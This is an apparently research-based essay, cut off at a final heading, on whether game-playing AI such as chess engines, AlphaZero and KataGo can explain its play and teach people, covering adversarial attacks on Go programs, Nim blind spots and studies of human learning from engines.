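# Beating an opponent and teaching a learner: testing whether game-playing AI has understanding that people can use

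## The proposed test and the ideas it needs

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play strategy games, especially chess and Go. It dates from the early 1950s, when Claude Shannon and Alan Turing worked out how a computer might choose a chess move. Researchers have mostly judged these programs by whether they win, and in chess and Go they now beat the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

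A person who loses to such a program gets little out of it beyond the news that a better move existed. A more demanding test begins when the game is over. The system that has won must then:

- explain why it won;
- find where this particular opponent is weak;
- make a person play better afterwards, with the program switched off.

### A four-move example

Fool's Mate is the quickest checkmate in chess. White moves the f-pawn one square, Black moves the king's pawn two squares, White moves the g-pawn two squares, and Black's queen moves to the edge of the board and gives checkmate (1 f3 e5 2 g4 Qh4). It is easy to explain why this is checkmate. White's pawn moves opened the diagonal from h4 to the white king, no white piece can block it, and the king has nowhere to go.

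The computer scientist Susan Epstein uses this game to show what a strong program can lack. In *Playing for More than the Win*, Epstein (2022) argues that the lesson for a beginner is that a mobile piece is a threat even from far away. Deep Blue could only have reported that better openings exist.

A program could win this game as Black using only a stored list of openings. Even if it can also give the explanation above, it still has not identified why this White player went wrong. The player may never check what the enemy queen can reach, or may know all about the diagonal and have moved too fast. These two kinds of player need different advice, and one game is not enough to tell them apart.

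A program can also learn an opponent's weaknesses without an explanation of them. It might find that the player advances the g-pawn early in twenty of a hundred old games, and steer towards those positions. It would win more often without explaining why the advance is bad. The player can also improve without help, since most people who lose to the same queen move three times stop allowing it.

A new position can test what such a player has learned. In From's Gambit, an opening that begins 1 f4 e5 2 fxe5 d6 3 exd6 Bxd6, the same diagonal is open even though White has not moved the g-pawn. A natural developing move such as 4 Nc3 allows the queen check on h4, and mate follows two moves later. Someone who learned only "leave the g-pawn alone" from Fool's Mate will miss the danger, while someone who learned that the open diagonal exposes the king has a chance of seeing it. Researchers use "transfer"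 to mean better performance on new, untaught problems.

The right lesson also depends on the learner. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a method for helping chess players at chosen moments. In a preliminary analysis, a weak enemy king was strongly associated with the moments chosen for low-skill players, but not with those chosen for high-skill players. One possible reason given in the paper is that weaker players need help finishing an attack, while stronger players already know how to deliver checkmate.

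### Michie's three grades and Epstein's worthy opponent

Teaching as a measure of machine learning goes back to 1988, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed three grades of machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets them out. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also puts what it has learned into symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches those rules to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the same data without its help.

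In noughts and crosses, for example, a program that plays better the more games it has seen is a weak learner. If it can also print a rule, such as "make two threats at once, because the other player can block only one", it is a strong learner. It earns the top grade only if people who read the rule play better than people who spent the same time looking at the same games without it.

That last comparison matters because people learn from examples anyway. A pupil who improves after a lesson might have improved just as much from the games alone, so Michie's criterion counts only the improvement beyond that. Later researchers measured this difference as a number called the explanatory effect, which can be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) applied Michie's criterion to simple two-person games and found that some machine explanations left people worse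 off than learning unaided. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) loosened the requirement for symbols by allowing the machine's output to take any format, including ordinary text and pictures.

Michie's scheme includes a pupil but no opponent. Epstein describes one in an earlier paper, *Building a Worthy Opponent*, from around 2000. People might want to play against a program because they enjoy a contest, want to improve, or like talking about the game with another enthusiast, so Epstein argues that a "worthy opponent" should offer competition, instruction and discussion. The model is a good human player, who forms a picture of the other player and decides accordingly, and who can give reasons for a move, including what would have happened otherwise.

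Part of the evidence came from a small experiment in which eight college students played three games against programs that never made a mistake. The games were noughts and crosses, a reversed version in which three in a row loses, and a sliding-piece game named achi. The students thought aloud as they played and afterwards rated 17 commonsense principles, such as taking a winning move when there is one. The more skilled players voiced most of these principles and used them more often than the less skilled players did.

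Epstein's own program, Hoyle, chose its moves in a similar way, by combining the advice of many small procedures that each stood for one reason. Epstein suggested that Hoyle could explain a move by paraphrasing the procedures that had favoured it. These would be the real reasons for the move, since they produced the choice. A program that relies on a transposition table, which stores positions it has already examined, can't explain its moves this way, because citing the table would satisfy nobody. But Hoyle played small games, and nobody has built a world-class chess or Go program that way.

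Programs in the style of Deep Blue were weak at Go, and Epstein believed that excelling at it would require a more human-like approach. If so, a strong Go program might also have had the concepts needed to explain its play. But AlphaGo became stronger than the best humans without those concepts, or at least without any in a form it could share. In a 2022 paper, Epstein accepts this and asks what programs lost in becoming so strong.

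The three-part test combines these ideas and does not appear to have a single inventor. The comparison between pupils with and without the machine's explanation comes from Michie, and the opponent and the conversation afterwards come from Epstein.

Recent chess research has concentrated on choosing moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026, covering humans, engines and language models. Of these, 63 dealt with choosing a move. Only six judged whether explanations were correct or useful, and five whether an explanation matched the process that had produced the decision. Seven were classed as human–AI synergy, but Ciancarini and Pareschi concede that this category does not separate people who perform better from teams that are better than either member. They labelled the research themselves, and nobody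 independently coded the whole set a second time, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess program of this kind, called an engine, has two parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation gives a number to each position where the search stops. Engines usually express this number in pawns or hundredths of a pawn, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn.

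The classic way to combine the two is minimax. Suppose an engine can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −2 to the engine. After B, the replies lead to positions worth +0.5 and +0.3. The engine assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the engine, so A is worth −2 and B is worth +0.3, and it plays B. Real engines repeat this over many levels. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, name Stockfish 18 as the strongest chess engine. It evaluates millions of positions per second. By Epstein's account, a grandmaster considers four or five next moves and rarely looks more than nine single moves ahead.

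Minimax does not model the individual opponent. If this opponent would miss the good reply to A nine times out of ten, A brings +2.5 on average (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2) and is the better practical choice. An engine that assumes best play cannot detect this, but it does not need to, because assuming the best reply is a safe way to win.

The number also doesn't explain why one move is better than another. In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4 where Stockfish ranks a push to c4 first. Press and Golubev point out that the evaluation gives this ranking but not the chess ideas behind it. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) quotes Anand as saying that people can still disagree with engines, but "we have lost the ability to explain why". *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often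 have limited practical value for human players.

AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero work differently from Deep Blue. Both are built around a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings the program adjusts during training. Given a position, AlphaZero's network proposes moves by giving each a probability, and scores the position by predicting the result of the game. The search then spends most of its effort on the promising moves, returns repeatedly to the best lines, and averages the scores it finds there. Unlike minimax, it deliberately leaves moves out. Plaat, who grew up with the older method, remembers this as an upset, because the reason for trying every move had been that a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack.

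AlphaZero's training data come from self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. The network starts with random settings. The program plays a game, using search to choose every move, and then adjusts the network so that the moves it proposes are closer to those the search chose and its predictions are closer to the game's result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program also learned partly from self-play, though Samuel had to supply the features it used.

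A program can become very strong through self-play, without any human games. But this training doesn't require the program to put what it learns into human words, though researchers have since extracted some of AlphaZero's ideas and taught them to grandmasters. The program also encounters only the mistakes of its own partly trained versions, which may differ from a club player's.

### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

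Players and engines alike have an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.50 each. A lead of 75 points gives 0.61, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. The weaker player expects the remainder, so 0.39 and 0.24. An expected score is not the same as a chance of winning: 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games make 0.76, and so do 52 wins and 48 draws.

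The formula helps in judging claims about teaching. Suppose lessons raise a player's rating by 75 points. Against an opponent who used to be an equal, the player's expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.61, or 11 extra points in 100 games. With no draws, a 100-game score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even 100 games would barely be enough to detect the gain. Testing learners on a fixed set of positions is usually far more practical.

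A rating also reduces a player's skill to one number, so it doesn't show why the player loses. Two people rated 1500 can lose for different reasons, one by missing simple threats and the other by playing without a plan in quiet endgames.

### Theory of mind and understanding

To find a person's weakness, a system needs something like theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, aims and intentions to others and to predict from them what others will do. The need is obvious in poker, where cards are hidden, but it also exists in chess, where both players see the whole board but differ in what they have noticed and what they expect. "Enough Rope", one of the principles Epstein gave the students, depends on this ability. The principle is to avoid blocking an opponent's losing move, which is good advice only if the opponent might play it. A system can predict such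 an error and still lack the separate skill of changing its own play because of it.

"Understanding" here means knowledge that can be put to several uses, including winning. Epstein gives the example of a fork, a move that makes two threats at once. A person who understands forks in noughts and crosses can play one, point one out, and pick up the idea more easily in chess. Deep Blue might have had a term for forks among the roughly 8,000 in its evaluation, but it had no way to indicate how much that term had counted in a given decision.

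It helps to ask about several uses because success at one can have more than one cause. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes this point about science. A model may predict well because it has found a real causal structure, because it has found a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or because it exploits an accident in its training data. More data of the same kind may not distinguish these cases. King concludes that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Much the same is true of winning, and a new kind of task can reveal when success depended on an accident.

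The definition doesn't fit every case. A grandmaster with no patience for pupils may teach nobody anything, but most people would still say that the grandmaster understands chess, so a failure to teach is weak evidence that understanding is missing. An engineer could also meet all three demands by joining an engine to a statistical model of the opponent and a stock of prepared lessons, even though these parts share no knowledge. Some philosophers would require more, such as a grasp of causes or some conscious experience of seeing the point. Whether understanding is more than knowledge with many uses remains an open question, but the three demands can be tested without settling it.

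## What winning shows, and what people learn from engines that only win

A high rating shows that a program reliably chooses good moves against the opponents it has met, in the kinds of position those games produced. For finding the best move in an ordinary chess middlegame, Stockfish is more trustworthy than any human adviser. But the rating gives little information about how well the program plays in positions it seldom reaches, and the knowledge behind its moves may be in a form that people can't use.

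Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A player can be a champion without being an expert, because a strong player can often steer the game into familiar positions. Zhou and Riis compare such a player to a fighter who would be hopeless in the jungle but can always choose to fight on the savanna, where he is superb.

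An Elo rating is closer to a measure of champions. It also ranks all players on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Go has produced an exception to this pattern.

### The strategy that beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its internal settings.

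The researchers' first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early when it played without search. They blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a second adversary. This one leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

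Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, each of which examines roughly one more position. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single list of ratings can describe these results.

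People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without help from a computer. The researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones. With that head start, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

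KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. That program also lost to ring attacks. The table gives results for the other versions, each against an attacker trained to beat it.

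| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, some training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped, since no attacker in the lower rows came near 97%. They worked less well at lower search settings. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits. Another won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, also at 512 visits, using an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give up two stones for nothing.

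The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and what lies inside them. Tseng and colleagues report that a human can easily handle all of them once someone has explained the danger. KataGo seems to have learned answers to particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused this gap, because a program has little reason to explore such positions when its opponent has identical habits. In theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo had evidently not reached one.

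### Nim, where the right move is always known

Nobody knows the best move in every Go position, so a study of Go can find blind spots but can't count them. Nim is a simpler game in which two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning method, known for over a century, is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column.

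Suppose the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and two fives. In binary, 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column, and the two fives cancel out. Any reply leaves an odd number of 1s in at least one column, and the first player can always make every column even again.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim by self-play. In this position, its network gave a probability of 97.4% to a losing move, taking eight counters from the last heap. The program had still not found the right move after more than four million simulations. The network did give 97.9% to the winning move on the board from which all its training games began (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), but the program had not learned the general method for winning.

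The network judged positions less accurately on larger boards. It correctly identified who was winning in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. Meanwhile, the programs' Elo ratings generally rose during training, though the seven-heap rating eventually levelled off. Zhou and Riis calculated these ratings from games against earlier versions of the same program, so a rating could rise even if every version had the same gap in its understanding.

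The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in March 2026. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) presents Nim as a diagnostic because every position has a known correct move to compare with the AI's.

Two further experiments suggest that the main problem is the network's difficulty with parity, not self-play alone. Nim depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn because changing a single counter can reverse the answer. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a plain lookup table for the five-heap game, move choices became about twice as accurate. They also invented a version in which each player owns certain heaps, so that parity no longer matters. The original network learned the best strategy for that game within ten rounds of training.

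These were small networks, and Zhou and Riis don't claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. Riis's later demonstration, *NIM* (Queen Mary University of London), gets a better result by giving the network the previous position as well as the current one, so that it can learn how to restore the balance after the opponent's move.

Chess has milder versions of the problem. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a real game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, examined over a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves. A traditional engine would typically find the checkmate almost instantly. In most games, search corrects the network's errors before they matter.

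### Chess from a shuffled starting position

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on the back rank and leaves the rest of the game essentially unchanged. Because the shuffle makes memorised openings useless, Chess960 is a convenient test for chess programs that have learned from huge collections of ordinary games.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) applied this test to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that chose its moves without any search. A version with 9 million adjustable settings had a blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess on Lichess, a free chess website, but a rating of 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2054 would expect to score about 0.95 points per game against one rated 1539. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different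 games and different sets of opponents, but the program dropped from the level of a strong club player towards that of an average amateur.

A later experiment in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) complicates this. The researchers trained a much larger transformer, with 270 million parameters, to copy Stockfish's moves. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, however, where it played both people and bots, its rating was slightly higher in Chess960 (1571) than in ordinary chess (1550).

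Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the opponents explain the difference. Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way from any starting position, but people rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffle makes them play worse too. If everyone gets worse together, the ratings don't change. The Lichess result shows only that the transformer's opponents had similar trouble, not that its moves were as good in Chess960.

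The transformer also made mostly legal moves in positions where it chose poor ones. About 99% of its moves in Chess960 were legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

### Humans have blind spots too

A defender of these programs can reply that humans also fail in unfamiliar positions. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the quality of professional Go players' moves hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply once superhuman programs arrived. Professionals had been missing better moves for decades, but few people would conclude that they didn't understand Go.

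A blind spot does not prove that a player lacks understanding, and more training or a different design has narrowed several of the gaps in these programs. How the player responds once someone has found the blind spot is better evidence. A human Go player who has lost to the ring attack can learn to avoid it from a short explanation, and can apply the lesson to rings of other shapes. KataGo still lost to variations after a great many extra training games, partly because nobody can explain anything to it in words. This comparison may be unfair to KataGo as a player, but a system that can't take in a general idea from outside is unlikely to be good at teaching one to people.

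### Testing with rules nobody has seen

Another way to get beyond familiar positions is to change the game. In Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, the computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri proposes the "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner. An AI system receives the rules of a game in plain English only when play begins. It must then play well without human help, and it fails if it breaks a single rule. The test extends general game playing, an older kind of competition in which programs receive unfamiliar rules in a formal language. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* covers a similar proposal for unfamiliar video games.

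AlphaZero would fail the Gardner test because it needs the rules before it can train. The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues would struggle even with Chess960. Its rate of illegal moves is 0.64%, so if it made 40 moves per game and its errors were independent, about 23% of games would contain at least one illegal move.

Chaudhri's test is good at exposing memorised play, but it would not have caught KataGo's weakness, since the ring attack works under the ordinary rules of Go. A language model that can write programs might also pass by coding a minimax search for each new game. That would be impressive reading and engineering, but it would not teach a human opponent why they had lost. The test measures how widely a system can play, but not whether anyone else can use what the system knows.

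### What professional Go players gained

People have nevertheless learned from game-playing programs that explain nothing. The earliest chess computers on sale were weaker than the best players, so people mainly used them as practice partners. Western European players had access to them from 1977, but Soviet players only from 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference to study the computers' effect, and found that they could help players who started out weaker and had few chances to train. A computer is always available for another game, which matters most to somebody with no strong opponents nearby.

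Go programs after AlphaGo were far better than anyone who used them. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019. The turning point was the 2017 release of Leela, the first freely available program stronger than the best professionals. For every move, the study compared the player's chance of winning after the move played with the chance after the program's best move.

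Before the release, the professionals' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players made fewer large errors, and their worst mistake in each game became smaller. Professionals can't use a program during a match, so they must have become better at playing without one.

Players at all levels improved, but less skilled professionals gained more than stronger ones, and younger players more than older ones. The gains were largest early in the game, the easiest part to study with a program. Players also chose the program's top-rated moves more often, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to an unrelated cause.

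The study by Shin and colleagues, which covers 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, suggests that professionals did more than memorise the program's moves. About 40% of the human moves matched the program's first choice, but the rest also improved after 2016. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games no longer follow any recorded sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

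New moves improved the most. Shin and colleagues looked at the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in earlier games. Before superhuman programs, these moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves on their quality index. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1, and professionals were also playing new moves earlier in the game.

Neither Go study has a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and both use a program to judge the moves. But the programs very probably caused much of the sudden rise, since its timing, after 66 nearly flat years, would otherwise be an odd coincidence.

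In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge of the game but reduced diversity. This can be consistent with the increase in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because players may abandon the old openings and then all take up the same new ones.

### What ordinary players gained from analysis on Lichess

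Most people who use an engine are not professionals who can study for hours a day. On Lichess, any player can click a button after a game and have Stockfish grade every move and show a better one. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,251 people through 403,010 rated games against bots, up to the first 50 per person. They chose games against bots because Lichess records whether someone has analysed a game but not who did it, and in these games the human is the only player with a reason to request the analysis.

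Players were more likely to request an analysis after a win (about 21%) than after a loss (11%). Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to look at their losses.

In the raw data, each analysed loss was associated with a 0.05-point increase in later move accuracy, and each analysed win with a decrease of the same size. Average accuracy was 88 out of 100. Even if these figures are taken at face value, a player would have to analyse 20 losses to gain one point.

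The larger problem is that keen players both analyse more games and improve faster. Riedl and Bogert tried to separate the effect of analysis from that of keenness by using factors that change how much players use analysis but should not otherwise affect how well they play. One was whether the player had discovered the feature yet. Another was how many games other people analysed that day, which partly reflects whether the service was working. After this correction, the average effect of the feedback was zero.

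That result depends on the correction. Keen players probably discover the button sooner, so the date of discovery is an imperfect substitute for random assignment, even though Riedl and Bogert also controlled for experience and time on the site. Fifty games is also a short time to improve at chess. Still, the study is good evidence that a simple comparison of engine users with non-users overstates the engine's effect.

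Stronger players also appeared to gain more from each analysis (0.037 points, against 0.021 for weaker players). Both figures include the effects of motivation, so they show which players improved more but not that the analysis was the cause. Riedl and Bogert also compared 42 updates to the website and found that the range of openings narrowed after updates that involved the analysis feature and widened after the others. They sorted the updates crudely, by whether the release notes contained the word "analysis", but the narrowing agrees with the study of professional Go.

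### Improvement is not proof of teaching

The findings differ on who benefits. Early chess computers helped weaker players most, and Go programs helped weaker professionals most, but stronger players benefited more on Lichess. One possible explanation is that a less skilled Go professional is still an expert, who can try out alternatives to an unexpected move and work out its purpose. A beginner who learns that a bishop move worsened their position by 1.3 pawns may not know how to use that information. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

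If the explanation is right, the professionals largely taught themselves. Choi and colleagues note that the feedback came without reasons. Players had to work out the reasons themselves, and could discuss them with colleagues and coaches who had studied the same programs.

The expert who copied the ring attack is an extreme case. The adversary gave no explanations, had no model of a human pupil, and couldn't beat an amateur, yet the expert learned a powerful and general strategy from its game records. A player's improvement is therefore not enough to show that a machine has taught them.

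Michie's comparison between pupils with and without the machine's explanation guards against this mistake. The Go studies suggest that this can be a demanding test. Professionals removed nearly a third of their average error with the help of programs that gave them only moves and winning chances, so a program that also explains itself has to help them improve further to show that its explanations add something.

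## Explaining why a move or a game was won

A player who has just lost to a program may want to know why it chose one move over another, what its plan was, or which moment decided the game. A method that answers one of these questions may help little with the others.

### One position and three questions

A short trap called Légal's mate raises all three. The game begins 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 d6 3 Bc4 Bg4 4 Nc3 g6. Black's bishop on g4 pins the knight on f3, so if the knight moves, the bishop can take White's queen. White moves the knight anyway and captures a pawn with 5 Nxe5. If Black then takes the queen, White checkmates with 6 Bxf7+ Ke7 7 Nd5.

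Taking the pawn on e5 is better than castling because it wins at least a pawn whatever Black does. If Black takes the knight (5 ... dxe5), White's queen takes the undefended bishop on g4. Castling is sound, but it gives Black time to bring a knight to c6. Taking on e5 then fails because that knight can recapture and guard the bishop from e5.

White's plan was to attack the pawn on f7, which only the black king defends. The bishop on c4 already aims at it, and the knight on c3 can jump to d5. This plan explains White's third and fourth moves as well as the fifth.

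The deciding moment is harder to name. Black's 4 ... g6 lost a pawn that 4 ... Nc6 would have saved, and taking the queen then lost the game. A common method is to look for the largest drop in winning chances. Counting drops in pawns would mislead, as Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, point out, because a pawn matters much more in a level game than in a won one. Lichess therefore converts an evaluation of *c* hundredths of a pawn into a winning chance:

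winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

Losing a pawn from a level position lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 41%, but going from nine pawns ahead to eight lowers it only from about 96% to 95%. If the game was level before 4 ... g6, that move lowered Black's chance by about 9 percentage points, and taking the queen lowered it by the other 41. A coach might still spend more of the lesson on 4 ... g6, where Black's trouble started.

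This method also relies on the program judging each position correctly at the time. In the ring attacks, KataGo's estimate often did not fall until just before the capture, long after the real mistake.

### Main lines, heat maps and reward bars

The simplest explanation is the engine's main line, the sequence of moves it calculates as best for both sides. For 5 Nxe5, a main line might continue 5 ... dxe5 6 Qxg4. It would leave out the checkmate, which happens only if Black makes the mistake of taking the queen. But a beginner will probably first ask why Black can't take the queen.

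A saliency map colours the parts of a position that most affected the program's choice. One can be made by removing each piece in turn and measuring how much the evaluation changes. In the Légal position, it would probably highlight the two bishops and the knights. It would not show what those pieces do together, and it could not highlight the absence of a black knight on c6, which the move depends on.

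*Explaining How a Neural Network Plays the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) presents a method meant to address the first of these problems in Go. It divides a network's score for a position among groups of stones that have a combined effect. This fits tactics better than scoring stones one at a time, though a person still has to work out what each group is doing.

Reward bars show how much of each kind of reward a program expects from each possible action, with one bar per kind. A viewer can see, for example, that the program accepts some damage in return for more points. The program must have learned to predict each kind of reward separately, and ordinary chess offers few rewards to separate because the only reward is the result. The bars also don't show how the expected gains would happen.

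### Showing the search itself

A program that plans ahead can also display its search tree. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) did this for Tug of War, a game they built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers. The soldiers march along two lanes, and a player wins by destroying an enemy base. Each decision covers the next 30 seconds.

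The program lists its 20 most promising purchases and 10 replies to each, and predicts the state of the game after each pair. From each predicted state it searches five more purchases and three replies to each, which gives 3,000 final states. A neural network scores these, and minimax picks the purchase. The display first shows only the best line, and the user can open other branches.

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues call the full tree a "sound and complete explanation" of the decision. That is a fair description of the search, but the tree doesn't explain why the network scored the final states as it did, and 3,000 states are too many for anyone to read.

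People can check single steps, however. Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours on 13 games that the program had lost, looking mainly at decisions just before a sudden drop in its estimated winning chances. In one prediction, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the opponent had troops but no building that could produce them. The program got these basic rules wrong even though, by its developers' estimate, it could beat most people with some experience of the game.

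### What viewers understood of the program

The Oregon State University group behind Tug of War also tested explanations on people who had not built the system. In an earlier experiment, 124 people watched a program play 4-Towers, a simple game in which a tank in the middle of the board must choose which of four quadrants to attack. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got reward bars, and one got both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the program's next action, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end, they described how they thought the program worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a fixed scheme.

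Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report that only the group given both saliency maps and reward bars described the program significantly better than the group given no explanation. Reward bars helped people predict the program's decisions more than saliency maps did, but success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group. The study found no evidence that any group got better at predicting over the session. So an explanation can help people describe a program better without helping them reliably predict what it will do next. Testing only description or only prediction could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

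In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, the group (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) then compared a search tree with a display of depth one, which listed possible actions and their values but no future states. The same program produced both displays, so they showed the same choices. Each display had 11 viewers, all students without AI training. Those who saw the tree made 48 statements about the program's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. Ten of the 11 tree viewers made at least one such statement, compared with five of the other 11. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a fuller display gives people more to comment on, and nearly half of the 48 statements only described what the tree showed.

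How people use an explanation may matter as much as what it contains. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) borrowed a debriefing routine from the US Army and tried it with 11 students. Before each stretch of play, the students wrote what they thought should happen. Afterwards they wrote what had happened and why, and only then saw the search tree. They finished by saying what they would change.

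In a later experiment, Dodge and colleagues gave two groups the same explanations but gave only one group the routine. People with the routine reported an average of 13.2 problems in the program's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those without it. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Committing to a prediction first probably helped, although the experiment did not test that step separately.

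### Programs that give reasons

Another approach is to make the program learn rules that people can read. A rule-learning system receives example positions, their outcomes and a vocabulary of terms such as "pinned" and "guarded", and searches for short logical rules that fit the examples. For the Légal position, a rule might allow a pinned knight to capture if nothing guards the pinning piece and taking the queen allows mate. If the program uses this rule to choose its move, the rule is also the real reason for the move. However, somebody has to supply a suitable vocabulary, and playing all of chess would require far too many rules for people to read.

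NooK, a bridge program from the French company NukkAI, combines given rules with neural networks that improve through practice. Freethink's *This AI can finally tell humans why we're losing* reports that it won 67 of 80 sets against eight of the world's best players in a modified version of bridge. The design should make NooK's decisions easier to trace than those of a pure neural network. But this result only measures how well NooK plays. Judging its explanations would require a bridge player to see its reasons and try to use them.

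Tencent's Think in Games starts from language models instead. According to The Decoder's *Tencent trains AI that can explain and execute game strategies*, the researchers took recordings of Honor of Kings, a mobile game between teams of five, and labelled the players' moves using a set of 40 broad actions such as "Secure dragon". A model had to pick the right action and explain it. In the second phase of training, it received one point for a correct action and nothing for an incorrect one. The best version chose correctly 90.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

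Giving a model a point for the correct action does not directly reward it for explaining that action truthfully, because it gets the same point whether its reason is good or poor. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how good its explanations are.

### How often chess commentary is wrong

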